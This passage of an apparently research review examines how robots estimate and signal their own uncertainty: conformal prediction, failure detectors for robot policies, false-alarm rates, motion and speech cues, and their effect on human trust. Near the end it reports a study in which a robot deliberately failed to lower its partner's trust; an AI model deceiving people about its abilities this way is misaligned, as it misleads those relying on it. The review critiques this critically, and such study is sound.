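This reasoning holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. In Ren's kitchen tasks, the robot met a target of 85% with both language models tested, but it needed help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with OpenAI's older GPT-3.5.

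The guarantee also applies only on average, so it would hold for a robot that kept the correct option in 99% of easy cases and only 54% of hard ones, if four in five cases were easy. It covers the robot's choice of plan but not its movements. In kitchen trials with PaLM 2 and a physical robot, the plan was right in 87% of trials, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. The method also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the model has a full description of the scene. Those assumptions can fail when the robot asks a bystander who doesn't know which bowl the user meant, or when the camera misses a child.

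Above all, new cases have to resemble the calibration cases. If engineers calibrate a robot in an office kitchen and it then works on a hospital ward, the 90% figure may no longer hold, and the calculation will not reveal this.

### Detectors that watch for failure

KnowNo checks a plan before the robot moves. Newer detectors run while the robot is moving and raise an alarm when a risk score crosses a threshold. Many set that threshold by conformal prediction, calibrated on successful attempts, so the target error rate limits how often they raise false alarms.

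Strict limits require a lot of data. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful attempts and a limit of 5%, so its threshold was the highest of the 19 scores. For a limit of 1%, the threshold would have to be the 20th of 19 scores, which doesn't exist. A team needs at least 99 successful attempts to set a limit of 1%, and at least 999 to set a limit of 0.1%.

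*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes detectors that monitor the policy's internal activity from those that observe the robot from outside. Internal activity can reveal trouble before it is visible, but engineers have to refit the detector for each policy. An external monitor, such as a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot will finish in time, can work with many policies.

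*SAFE* reports that a robot's failing attempts at different tasks produce similar patterns of internal activity, which it calls a "failure zone". Its detector is a small network trained to recognise this zone. In simulation, the best version averaged an AUROC of 0.78 on unfamiliar tasks, against about 0.54 to 0.62 for scores based on raw action probabilities.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) combines two checks to detect failures without needing examples of them. The first measures how far the policy's internal activity is from anything in its training data. The second compares successive plans, since these policies plan several movements ahead and then replan before carrying them all out. If the plans keep differing on where the hand should go, the attempt is probably going wrong. The first check tends to detect failure earlier, and the second is better at catching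 jerky, erratic movement.

*ActProbe* (2026) needs only the robot's movement commands, so it would suit a robot whose maker keeps its software closed. The paper reports that the method raises alarms before a failure becomes visible and is better than *SAFE* at early detection.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang et al., 2026) compared several of these detectors with its own, VLA-TuG. An alarm counted as early only if it came no later than the moment the mistake became apparent. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, VLA-TuG gave early warning of 53% of failures on familiar simulated tasks and raised false alarms on 9% of successful attempts. On unfamiliar tasks, it gave early warning of only 35% of failures, and its false-alarm rate rose to 16%, above the limit.

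The team also averaged the share of failures caught early over all false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Random alarms would score at most about 20%. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, VLA-TuG scored 39% to 48% and the team's version of ActProbe scored 14% to 30%. That version did worse than *SAFE* in all five simulated settings, although ActProbe's developers had reported the opposite. On an unfamiliar task with a real robot arm, VLA-TuG scored 26%, not much better than chance. This is the most relevant figure here because bystanders will meet physical robots in unfamiliar situations, but it comes from only eight tasks and varied widely between them.

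A warning can also count as "early" by this definition and still leave no time to react. In some of *SAFE*'s real-robot examples, the alarm came only after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

One remedy is to let the detector keep learning. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a detector that updated itself during use flagged 48% of failing attempts within the time the fastest successful attempt took, compared with 39% for a fixed detector. But when several conditions changed together, false alarms rose from about 8–9% of successful attempts to 19–37%.

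A robot asking for help would also need to indicate what was wrong. VLA-TuG predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, its top three guesses included the right type in 56% to 60% of cases, compared with 43% for random guessing, and a message based on its first guess alone would usually be wrong.

### Why most warnings can be false

Even a much better detector would run into the false-alarm problem that Parasuraman and Riley described, because failures may be rare. Suppose that 2% of a robot's actions fail, and that a detector catches 90% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 10% of the successes. In 1,000 actions, it gives 18 right warnings and 98 false ones, so only about 16% of the 116 warnings precede a failure. In general, by Bayes' rule:

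Share of warnings that are right = (failure rate × catch rate) ÷ (failure rate × catch rate + success rate × false-alarm rate)

Catching every failure would barely help, since only 20 of 118 warnings (17%) would be right. For half the warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8%.

Published results can hide this problem because researchers need many failures to test a detector. In the simulated data that Podolinsky's team used for the 10% limit, 58% of attempts failed, and about 90% of VLA-TuG's alarms on familiar tasks were right. If 2% of attempts had failed, only about one alarm in ten would have been a timely warning.

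The failure rate also changes with the surroundings. *SAFECAST* (2026) collected attempts by a policy called π0 in familiar simulated scenes and in versions with altered images or instructions. About 4% of the familiar attempts failed, compared with 29% of the altered ones. A detector that caught 90% of failures and raised false alarms on 10% of successful attempts would be right in 27% of its warnings in the familiar scenes and 79% in the altered ones. The same warning light would therefore be much more reliable in some places than in others, and a bystander couldn't tell which.

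A false warning can still be useful. In the example with a 2% failure rate, the chance of failure is 16% when the robot gives a warning and about 0.2% when it doesn't. If a failure is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, the robot should pause whenever the chance of failure is above about 1%, so it would be worth pausing for all 116 warnings.

### Where to put the threshold

A lower threshold catches more failures and raises more false alarms. The table applies the rates Podolinsky and colleagues measured for VLA-TuG to 1,000 attempts, 20 of which fail.

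| False-alarm limit | Familiar tasks: failures caught in time | Familiar tasks: false alarms | Unfamiliar tasks: failures caught in time | Unfamiliar tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 91 | 7 | 153 |
| 20% | 15 | 188 | 12 | 365 |
| 40% | 18 | 368 | 17 | 684 |

It would make sense for a robot to use a low threshold for its own caution and a higher one for signals to the people around it. A robot could slow down 188 times in 1,000 attempts without bothering anyone much, but people may learn to ignore a light that flashes that often for no visible reason.

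The threshold also has to allow for how often the detector checks. If it checks 100 times during an attempt, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, 63% of successful attempts will set it off. Podolinsky's team therefore calibrated the threshold on the highest score in each attempt. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) requires the score to stay above the threshold for three frames in a row, which filters out brief spikes but delays the alarm.

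Most methods always return a threshold, however poor the detector. VLA-TuG has an optional procedure that searches for a threshold meeting two targets, a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures caught early. If the calibration data can't support both, it returns nothing, which is useful to know before fitting a warning light. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it found no acceptable threshold in any of 14 test runs, and with limits from 15% to 50% it found none in 4 to 7 of them. When it did return a threshold, both targets were always met on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks the false-alarm rate stayed within the limit in only 40% to 86% of runs.

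### Failures that no detector catches

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their failure detector can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction, because the robot's internal activity looks normal and its plans agree with each other. They warn that nobody should rely on the detector's predictions alone for safety around people. Other failures have no early signs, as when someone knocks the table just as the gripper closes.

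A more basic problem for bystanders is that these detectors define failure by the robot's task. The researchers labelled an attempt a success if the mushroom ended up on the plate or the drawer was shut. The tests covered objects on tables and in kitchens, not people walking past. Under this kind of labelling, a robot that delivered its crate but knocked over a toddler on the way would still count as successful. The martial-arts routine in Xinjiang could also have counted as a success.

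Researchers could also label harm to bystanders as failure, but they could not ethically collect many examples with real people. Simulation and staged near-misses could supply some. An external monitor with a camera on the corridor wall might also detect a child whom the robot's sensors had missed.

The robot can also track which parts of the floor it has not observed. In the hospital corridor, it can calculate from the camera's position and the crate's size that everything below knee height in front of it is out of view. This calculation doesn't depend on a learned policy's confidence or on how often the robot fails. The robot could use it to give an accurate warning to keep children away from its feet, even while its software reported a clear path.

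## How can a robot show doubt or inability, and do people read it correctly?

The humanoid in the hospital corridor can work out that it can't see the floor, but the visitor still needs a way to find out. The robot could tell her, show her on a screen, flash a light or move in a way that looks unsure. These signals differ in how much they can express and in who is likely to miss them.

| Channel | What it can express | Who is likely to miss it |
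|---|---|---|
| Speech | Almost anything, including the limit, the reason for it and what people should do | Deaf people, people wearing headphones, people who don't know the language |
| Text, numbers or a chart on a screen | Exact limits and degrees of confidence | Blind people, young children, anyone behind the robot |
| Lights and simple sounds | That something is wrong, or a rough level of doubt | Anyone who hasn't learned the code |
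| Movement | Rough degrees of doubt and some physical failures | Blind people, anyone looking elsewhere |

### Words, numbers and transcripts

A robot can tell the visitor all she needs to know in one spoken sentence, such as "I can't see the floor, so please keep the child away from my feet." Degrees of doubt are harder to put into words. *Expressing uncertainty in Human-Robot interaction* (Bartneck and Moltchanova, 2020) tested how people match phrases such as "likely" and "almost certainly not" to percentages, using statements about autonomous vehicles. The phrases had a preferred order, but people matched them to percentages less consistently than the researchers had hoped. The paper recommends giving a number as well, although it notes that laypeople can misunderstand numbers too.

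A robot can also sound unsure. Chen and Yao (2025), in *To 'errr' is robot*, showed 63 people videos of a humanoid responding to requests, sometimes fluently and sometimes hesitantly. In a memory test, people were more likely to remember the hesitant answers as refusals. Another 59 people, who heard the same conversations as exchanges between humans, showed the same bias to the same degree. People can therefore think a robot is refusing to help when it says "um" because it may be unable to.

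Designers could easily overlook this problem, because a voice can sound natural and still give people the wrong idea. In two earlier studies cited in *Processing of prosodic cues of uncertainty in autistic and non-autistic adults*, adding hesitations to synthetic speech did not change how natural it sounded to listeners. Silence is also ambiguous. *Confidence in uncertainty* (Loth, Jettka and colleagues, 2018) notes that many machines reply late simply because their speech recognition waits until the person has finished talking.

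A screen can show what the robot has perceived. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, studied conversations with a Pepper robot whose tablet displayed the words it had picked up. In two conversations that the researchers analysed closely, people accepted what the robot did until they read the transcript, then treated it as a mistake. They were right, because the robot had misheard them. But as the conversations went on, people looked at the tablet more and at the robot's head and gestures less. A bystander who is reading a screen isn't watching the robot's arms and feet.

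### A chart or a slower arm

In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) compared showing a robot's confidence on a screen with showing it through movement. They told 36 people that a mishap at a factory might have made some pills defective. A robot arm conveyed how confident it was in each box of pills and put the box in a package, and the participant decided whether to ship the package or send it for testing. For half the participants, a phone on the arm displayed 100 pill-box icons and highlighted more of them when the robot was more confident. For the others, the arm hovered over the box for up to six seconds and then carried it more slowly the less confident it was.

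In a pre-test, 60 people tried to identify the robot's level of confidence from videos. They were right 79% of the time with the icons and 67% with the combination of hovering and slow carrying. With the movement, they identified low confidence 97% of the time but high or complete confidence only about half the time, probably because the difference in timing between those two levels was hard to notice. A fall in confidence from 100% to 90% added 0.6 seconds of hovering and half a second of carrying, while a fall to 16% added five seconds of hovering and four of carrying.

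In the main experiment, people who watched the arm tended to describe it as either confident or not. Most people who saw the icons set themselves a confidence threshold, often around 95%, and several changed it during the experiment. People with icons shipped an average of 4.7 out of ten packages, compared with 7.0 for those who watched the arm. When the robot reported 100% confidence ten times in a row, 7 of the 18 people with icons shipped every package, compared with 12 of the 18 who watched the arm. Several people with icons said the robot seemed overconfident.

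Schömbs and colleagues count shipping all ten as the correct decision. But participants never learned whether any pills were defective, and a robot's stated confidence can be badly wrong, so they had reason to doubt an unbroken run of 100%. People who watched the arm had less reason for suspicion, because an arm that never hesitates seems to be working normally.

Both groups seem to have overestimated the robot's confidence in the round where it was lowest. It averaged roughly 35%, but the groups' mean estimates were 48% with the icons and 54% with the movement. However, the question was about the robot's average "uncertainty", so some people may have answered on the opposite scale.

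### What pauses and speed suggest

In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the timing but not the path of a robot arm as it handed over a cup. They first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words. Many of the adjectives suggested low confidence. Some of these, such as "deliberate", also implied ability, while others, such as "hesitant", did not.

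Another 40 people then rated four versions of the movement. Pausing made the robot seem less confident, less competent and less natural. Moving slowly also made it seem less confident, though not significantly less competent, and made the cup seem heavier. A robot that slows down because it is unsure may therefore look as if it is carrying something heavy.

Zhou and colleagues explain the effect on confidence with a model of the observer, similar to the one for legible motion. The observer assumes that the robot gathers better information when it moves slowly, and the best information when it stands still, but that it also has to save time. The robot is therefore expected to keep this cost low:

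Cost = k × time taken + 1 ÷ final precision

Precision is how exact the robot's knowledge is, and k is the penalty for each second the robot takes. Suppose a confident robot starts with a precision of 1 and an unsure one with 0.5, and a one-second pause adds 0.5 to either. The pause cuts the last term from 1 to 0.67 for the confident robot and from 2 to 1 for the unsure one. If k is 0.6, the cut outweighs the penalty only for the unsure robot, so an observer who sees a pause has reason to think the robot is unsure. The model's predictions correlated strongly (0.86) with people's ratings of eight timings, but the team had tuned the model to those same ratings.

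People also hesitate when two of them reach for the same thing. Moon (2012), in *What should a robot do?*, recorded human hesitations, extracted their typical pattern of acceleration and programmed a robot arm to reproduce it. People recognised the movement as hesitation both when watching the robot and when working with it. But teamwork and people's opinion of the robot did not differ significantly between the hesitating arm and one that stopped abruptly.

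A later version responded to the person's movements in real time, so the robot and the person could settle who went first. Moon, in *Negotiating with robots*, found that this resolved conflicts faster and improved the outcome of the task. Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021), in *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts*, also report positive results compared with a robot that simply stopped. Hesitation may help more when the person can respond to it than when they can only recognise it. But as Schömbs and colleagues point out, these gestures express uncertainty about who has priority. A robot that is unsure what its camera has picked up needs to convey a different kind of uncertainty.

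### Confident, curious, hesitant and fearful

Bector and colleagues tried to make a robot express several kinds of uncertainty about what it perceives. They describe its behaviour along two dimensions, each running from −1 to 1. *Commitment* is how far the robot moves towards its goal or withdraws from it. *Vigilance* is how much of its movement goes into checking and gathering information. Confidence combines high commitment with low vigilance, curiosity is high on both, and fear combines low commitment with high vigilance. Hesitance is near zero on both.

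Each dimension is a weighted combination of two qualities from Laban Movement Analysis, a system for describing human movement. Strong, sudden movement raises commitment, while tightly controlled movement with shifting attention raises vigilance.

To apply this to a robot arm, the team split the velocity of its hand into two parts. Movement straight towards or away from the goal expresses commitment. Sideways movement expresses vigilance, because it gives a camera on the wrist a new angle on the object. Suppose the hand is half a metre from a cup and moves at 10 centimetres per second, at 37° to the line between them. It approaches at 8 centimetres per second and moves sideways at 6, so the direction from the hand to the cup changes by about 7° per second.

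A pause reduces both parts of the motion to zero, and a retreat reverses the first part. In a gaze shift, the hand moves around the object while the camera stays pointed at it. The arm can also tilt or shiver while its hand stays in place.

The team showed 55 people four animations of an arm approaching an object. Viewers described each in their own words, then chose from a list of confident, curious, hesitant, fearful, "none" and "other".

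| Intended state | Main features of the movement | Viewers who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | One pause, direct approach | 47 (85%) |
| Curious | Two pauses, gaze shifts of 20° | 29 (53%) |
| Hesitant | Five pauses, three slow retreats, slower approach | 34 (62%) |
| Fearful | Four pauses, one abrupt retreat, a shiver | 38 (69%) |

The intended state was the most common answer each time. However, 13 people thought the arm looked hesitant when it was meant to look curious, and 14 thought it looked fearful when it was meant to look hesitant.

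All four videos played side by side and all four states were on the list of six options, so people could work out some answers by elimination. The results should therefore be compared with a higher baseline than the 17% or so expected from random guessing. Someone who recognised the confident arm and matched the other three at random would get each of those right a third of the time, and the results are still well above that. The most frequent words in the descriptions viewers wrote before seeing the list were "confident", "curious", "confused" and "scared", which also supports the design.

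The team then changed one feature at a time and asked people which of two videos expressed the intended state more strongly. Thirteen of 20 changes produced a significant preference. For example, 54 people judged the arm more hesitant when it retreated five times than when it retreated once, and one judged the reverse. Larger gaze shifts made the arm look more curious, but a larger shiver did not make it look significantly more fearful.

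Longer pauses, more retreats and a slower approach each made the hesitant arm seem more hesitant and the fearful one more fearful. These features can show that a robot is in difficulty, but they are poor at showing what kind.

The viewers judged isolated animations and did not have to rely on the robot. The researchers did not ask them what they thought the arm was unsure about or what they would do beside it. Designers set the movements by hand, so the arm was not responding to real uncertainty. The viewers also knew more about robots than many bystanders would, as only 4 of the 55 said they were unfamiliar with them.

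A bystander would probably see less of the movement too. The hesitant arm's five pauses alone last more than eight seconds. Someone who watches for two seconds might see only one pause, and all four movements, including the confident one, contain at least one pause.

### Acting out a failed attempt

A robot may be sure of its goal but physically unable to reach it, for example if a cup is too heavy to lift. If it just stops, onlookers may not know what it was trying to do or why it stopped. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) had a simulated robot act out the attempt. Its hand stayed on the cup while its elbow rose the way the hand would have if the lift had worked.

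The planner searches for a smooth, collision-free movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base imitate the missing movement of the hand. For each of these body parts, it calculates:

Score = length of missing movement × length of body part's movement × (cos θ)^k

θ is the angle between the two movements, and k sets how much direction matters compared with size. Suppose the hand should have risen 20 centimetres. The elbow could rise 10 centimetres straight up, or move 15 centimetres at 45° to the vertical. With k = 1, the scores are 200 and 212, so the planner picks the larger, slanting movement. With k = 3, the value the team used in its study, the scores are 200 and 106, and the elbow goes straight up.

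Preliminary tests showed that people understood the attempt best when the robot made it quickly, returned at a moderate speed and repeated it. In the main study, 120 people in the United States watched videos of tasks such as lifting the heavy cup, opening a locked cabinet and pushing a shelf that would not move. Half saw the acted attempts, and the others saw the robot repeatedly back away and return to the point where it had failed.

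With the acted attempts, 95% of people picked the right goal, compared with 60% for the repeated failures. The improvement was largest for the pushing tasks, because reaching for a cup already suggests an intention to lift it.

People also ranked five possible reasons for the failure. After the repeated failures, the correct reason had an average rank of 3.02, about what random ordering would give. After the acted attempts, it improved to 1.98. On average, people also found the wrong reasons less convincing after the acted attempts. These included a breakdown, not knowing how to do the task and waiting for permission. The method isn't designed to show whether the cup is too heavy or the robot too weak, but onlookers rarely need to know which.

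For bystanders, the method's main limitation is that it can't express failures of perception. A robot can use its elbow to imitate lifting, but not to imitate failing to detect a toddler. The humanoid in the corridor could lean to one side as if to look round its crate, much like a gaze shift in Bector's study. This might suggest to the visitor that something is blocking its view, and could even give its camera a view of the floor. Kwon and colleagues did not test this kind of movement.

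### Caution, courtesy, breakdown or fear

*Dance2Hesitate* (2026), which presents a dataset of hesitant robot movements taught by dancers, notes that people use hesitation to negotiate right of way, communicate uncertainty and soften commitments. The setting often shows which of these a pause means. If a robot pauses when it and a person reach for the same object, it looks like an offer to let the person go first, while a pause with its arm over a box of pills looks like doubt about the pills.

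In a corridor, the setting doesn't show why the humanoid has paused. If the visitor thinks it has stopped to let her pass, she will probably walk past it with the toddler. If she thinks it is unsure whether the floor is clear, she has a reason to keep away. She may also think it has broken down and go closer to look. Recognising hesitation doesn't tell her which of these to do, and a few spoken words explaining the pause would help her more than a better imitation of human hesitation.

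Extreme uncertainty may not be visible. In Bector's model, it leads to inactivity, in which the robot neither moves nor checks its surroundings. The team left this state out of the study because a motionless arm gives viewers nothing to recognise. An onlooker can't tell such a robot from one that is switched off, although it may start moving again at any moment.

Most viewers recognised fearful movement, and it might make people more careful. But fear suggests a cause and a likely next step. A person who sees an animal shrink back looks for whatever frightened it, and may expect it to keep its distance. A robot that shivers because its camera image is unclear may not have detected any threat, and may continue towards the person a second later. Someone could correctly choose "fearful" from a list and still be wrong about what the robot will do.

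A robot that appears afraid could also influence people by gaining their sympathy, as the robot that displayed regret over a dropped egg seems to have done. The fearful arm's abrupt movement could startle or strike someone standing behind it, because the arm accelerated backwards more than three times as hard as the hesitant one. Slowing down or looking again seems less likely to mislead people, because it can reduce the robot's uncertainty or the harm it might do.

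### People who miss or misread the signal

A robot arm's hesitation tells a blind person little. She may hear the motors stop, but that could equally mean that the robot has parked. Speech would work for her but not for a deaf person, and a toddler couldn't read a written warning. Schömbs and colleagues suggest that movement could help people with limited literacy, but they did not test this.

One remedy is to give the same message through several channels, which mainly helps people who can't perceive one of them. In the tests with the four-legged robot Spot, combining signals did not make viewers more accurate than explicit signals alone, but those tests measured average accuracy, which could miss this benefit.

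Lights and simple sounds can reach people who aren't looking at a screen or don't know the local language, but people have to learn what the signals mean. Visitors to the Munich museum often misread lights that showed which way a robot would turn, even though drivers use a similar convention. There is no equally familiar light for doubt, so a beep or a flash may be more useful for drawing attention to a spoken or written message than for replacing it. Schömbs and colleagues left colour out of their icons, partly to make them accessible and partly because people from different cultures may interpret it differently.

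Some cues may work in more than one culture. Longer or added pauses made a robot arm look less confident both in Zhou's experiments, where all the participants were from the United States, and in Bector's, where 45 of the 55 were Indian or Chinese. But neither team compared cultures directly, and Bector's team recruited through a university campus and a research group's website, so its participants may have more in common with Zhou's than their backgrounds suggest.

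Social meanings may vary more. Chen and Yao say people tend to hear hesitation as refusal because of etiquette, which differs between societies. A robot in an airport can't tell which etiquette a stranger has learned. For anything that affects the stranger's safety, a plain instruction in several languages, with a picture for people who can't read it, would be harder to misinterpret than an unsure voice or a pause.

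## Does admitting limits lead people to rely on robots more wisely?

People can understand a robot's signal without acting on it. The visitor in the hospital corridor could hear that the humanoid can't see the floor and still lead the toddler past its feet. To find out whether a signal helps, researchers have to measure what people do as well as what they say about the robot.

A person relies on a robot wisely if she follows it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong. Relying on it less does not ensure this, since a person who ignores a usually reliable robot at random will make more mistakes. *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar ideal for trust, which should rise and fall with the robot's performance from moment to moment.

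A maker can disclose a robot's limits before anyone uses it. The robot can show its confidence continuously while it works, warn people just before it is likely to fail, or apologise and explain afterwards. An apology can only affect what people do after the failure.

### Disclosure before use

The simplest disclosure is a general statement that the robot can make mistakes. The robot in Holbrook's study made such a statement, but people still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed with them.

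Kellij and Kerstholt, in *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, tested a more precise statement, though with a chatbot instead of a robot. They analysed the answers of 606 people who watched a two-minute video of a first responder asking the chatbot about an emergency. Some participants had read that the chatbot was about 75% correct. Others had read this and also saw colours marking which information was more or less certain. The rest read nothing about its reliability. The chatbot used humanlike language in half the videos and machine-like language in the other half.

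Neither the reliability information nor the style of language significantly changed trust. Average trust in all six groups was between 4.71 and 4.97 on a seven-point scale.

One reason may be that many people didn't take the information in. Only 48% to 63% of those who received it remembered receiving any, even after the researchers excluded 309 people who rushed through the instructions or the video. People's guesses were also close to the 75% figure without it. Those who read nothing about reliability guessed that the chatbot was right 68% to 69% of the time, while those who read the figure guessed 70% to 73%. The result might be different for a machine that people badly overestimate.

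In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues give another reason why disclaimers may fail. People don't read manuals, and even those who know a robot's limits react automatically to its eyes, speech and movement. They also assume that a robot with one skill has the other skills that go with it in humans. They find it hard to imagine, for example, that a robot able to tutor a child may be unable to recognise that the child is choking. Malle and colleagues doubt that explicit information can override these reactions, but they say experiments could test this.

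Even people who remember and believe a general disclaimer can't tell from it which cases the robot will get wrong. The disclaimer can justify a precaution that is easy enough to take every time, such as keeping children away from the robot's feet, but it can't help them decide whether to follow the robot's advice in a particular case.

### Confidence while the robot works

A live signal can provide this missing information. *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) describes an early test. Operators supervised a robot whose reliability dropped at different times, and they could change how much control they left to it. Their pay depended on how well they followed the correct path, avoided obstacles and did secondary tasks.

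Yanco, who co-wrote the paper on this experiment, summarises its results in *Designing Robots for Humans*. Twelve people worked without feedback about the robot's confidence, and 16 worked with it. The feedback did not change trust, but it improved how people divided control between themselves and the robot. It also increased their workload and made them switch modes more often. Yanco advises giving feedback only when the robot is failing.

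The comparison is weak because the groups were small and differed in age. The people without feedback were 37 on average and those with it were 22, so age may account for some of the difference in how they used the controls. According to a report on the wider project, published on the grants database Grantome, feedback does increase workload but can improve trust.

Trust ratings may be a poor guide to the effects of feedback. An earlier experiment, *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), found that people's trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. The 2013 experiment also found that questionnaires given at the end of a run can hide an early loss of trust.

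*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) provides clearer evidence about behaviour. Its data came from 140 people who took part online in three simulated missions, each with eight buildings to search. A robot scanned each building first and said whether it was safe. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart the mission.

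The robot was always right for about half the participants, but for the others it had a faulty camera and sometimes failed to detect gunmen. The robot gave its verdict alone, with its confidence as a percentage, or with a description of what each sensor had detected. The table shows the results for the faulty robot.

| What the faulty robot reported | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Successful missions |
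|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Verdict and confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly improved decisions and mission success, but neither significantly changed how often people followed the robot. Decisions can improve without a change in that overall rate if people follow more of the robot's good advice and less of its bad advice.

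The averages make a rough estimate possible. The robot was wrong in about 16.7% of cases. Let *a* be the share of all decisions in which people followed correct advice, and *b* the share in which they followed wrong advice. Then:

*a* + *b* = share of advice followed

*a* + (0.167 − *b*) = share of correct decisions

With the verdict alone, this gives *a* = 0.647 and *b* = 0.095, so people followed about 78% of the robot's correct advice and 57% of its wrong advice. When the robot also stated its confidence, they followed about 96% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice. These estimates assume the same error rate in each group. Stated confidence helped people tell good advice from bad, which Lee and See call resolution.

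However, the conditions were favourable. When the camera missed a gunman, the other sensors often gave conflicting readings, so the robot's confidence fell when it was wrong. The confidence scores of many learned policies are much less informative. Participants also found out after each building whether the robot had been right, so they could learn a rule such as ignoring advice below 75% confidence.

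The experiment also didn't test a limitation signal, such as "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time", although Wang's software could generate one. The results therefore support telling people how sure the robot is in each case, or what it has detected, but they don't show whether a statement about its permanent weaknesses would have worked as well.

### A cue at the moment of decision

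A robot can also signal only when trouble is likely. Van den Brule, Bijlstra and colleagues tested this in two experiments in *Warning Signals for Poor Performance Improve Human-Robot Interaction*. Some participants learned that a robot's gestures predicted poor performance, while others did not. The idea was that people who recognised a warning could step in and make sure the task succeeded. As the title indicates, the warnings improved the interaction. But someone passing the robot for the first time would not have learned what the gestures meant.

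Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, based their warnings on the person's behavior. In their method, a person overtrusts the machine if she leaves a task to it when she is more likely to do it correctly by hand, and undertrusts it if she does the task herself when the machine is more likely to do it correctly. The software can detect both from her choices, without asking how much she trusts the machine.

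They tested the method on overtrust with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could leave the inspection to the drone or check the picture themselves. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but only 50% of the time once a thunderstorm began. An on-screen gauge always showed the drone's current reliability. Participants had read that people who checked the pictures themselves were right about 75% of the time.

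Four of the five groups also received a cue if they kept choosing the drone during the storm. The cue was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the written message "This choice might not be a good idea." Of the 194 participants, 116 completed enough inspections to be included in the analysis.

| Cue | Inspected by hand in good weather | Inspected by hand in the storm | Correct results in the storm |
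|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |

People without a cue did not significantly change their behaviour, although they could hear the thunder and see the gauge fall. During the storm, only the group with the written message inspected by hand significantly more often than the group without a cue. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the written message significantly improved a more sensitive measure of how well people and drone together distinguished damaged roads from undamaged ones.

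The gain in accuracy is about what we would expect if the message's only effect were to get people to take over. People who inspected by hand in the storm were right about 86% of the time. If people did 63% of the inspections at that rate and left the rest to a drone that was right half the time, about 73% of the results would be correct, close to the 72% observed.

This doesn't prove that the message gave people a more accurate idea of the drone. The message was about their choice, and they may simply have followed its suggestion. If so, a mistaken message could have misled them just as easily. Some people may also have kept using the drone because they had a time limit and inspecting by hand took longer.

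The gauge failed, but McGuirl and Sarter had earlier found that continually updated confidence information improved both trust calibration and team performance. Okamura and Yamada suggest that their participants noticed the gauge but had too little time to learn what a drop in its reading meant for the results. A gauge may therefore be more useful to a regular operator than to a newcomer.

The cues that worked best in these studies improved on a general disclaimer by addressing the case at hand, so people could treat it differently from the others, and by coming while people could still change their decision. The written message also made clear that it was about the participant's own choice, whereas people had to work out what the gauge or the cartoon eyes meant for that choice.

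A robot can also reduce people's trust without telling them anything. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that cleared a table with a human partner and estimated how much the partner trusted it. The robot built trust by moving low-risk objects first, and sometimes failed deliberately in order to adjust that trust and improve the team's performance. The experiments involved 201 people in simulation and 20 with a real robot. Deliberate failure may prevent overreliance, but it gives the partner false evidence about what the robot can do. A timely spoken warning could encourage the same caution without misleading anyone.

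### Apologies after a failure

After a robot fails, it can try to win back people's trust, which researchers call *trust repair*. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment with 30 students and a four-legged robot that had an arm and a small screen. The robot fetched foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. In each task, it first succeeded and displayed a happy face. It then failed, displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

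| Average trust (0 to 100) | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After the success | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After the failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
| After the apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a pause to reflect | 65.2 | 61.0 |

After the apology, participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. But every participant received an apology, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. People may have become less annoyed over time, or changed their ratings because the researchers asked the same questions again.

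Ratings of the robot also recovered unevenly after it apologized in the fetching task. Warmth and communication returned to the high 70s, but competence reached only the low 60s. This is fairly sensible, since an apology provides some evidence of how politely a robot behaves but almost none about whether it will drop another brick.

After the robot's first failure, 90% of participants said they would give it another chance at a similar task. After the second, only 63% did, so repeated apologies did not fully make up for repeated errors.

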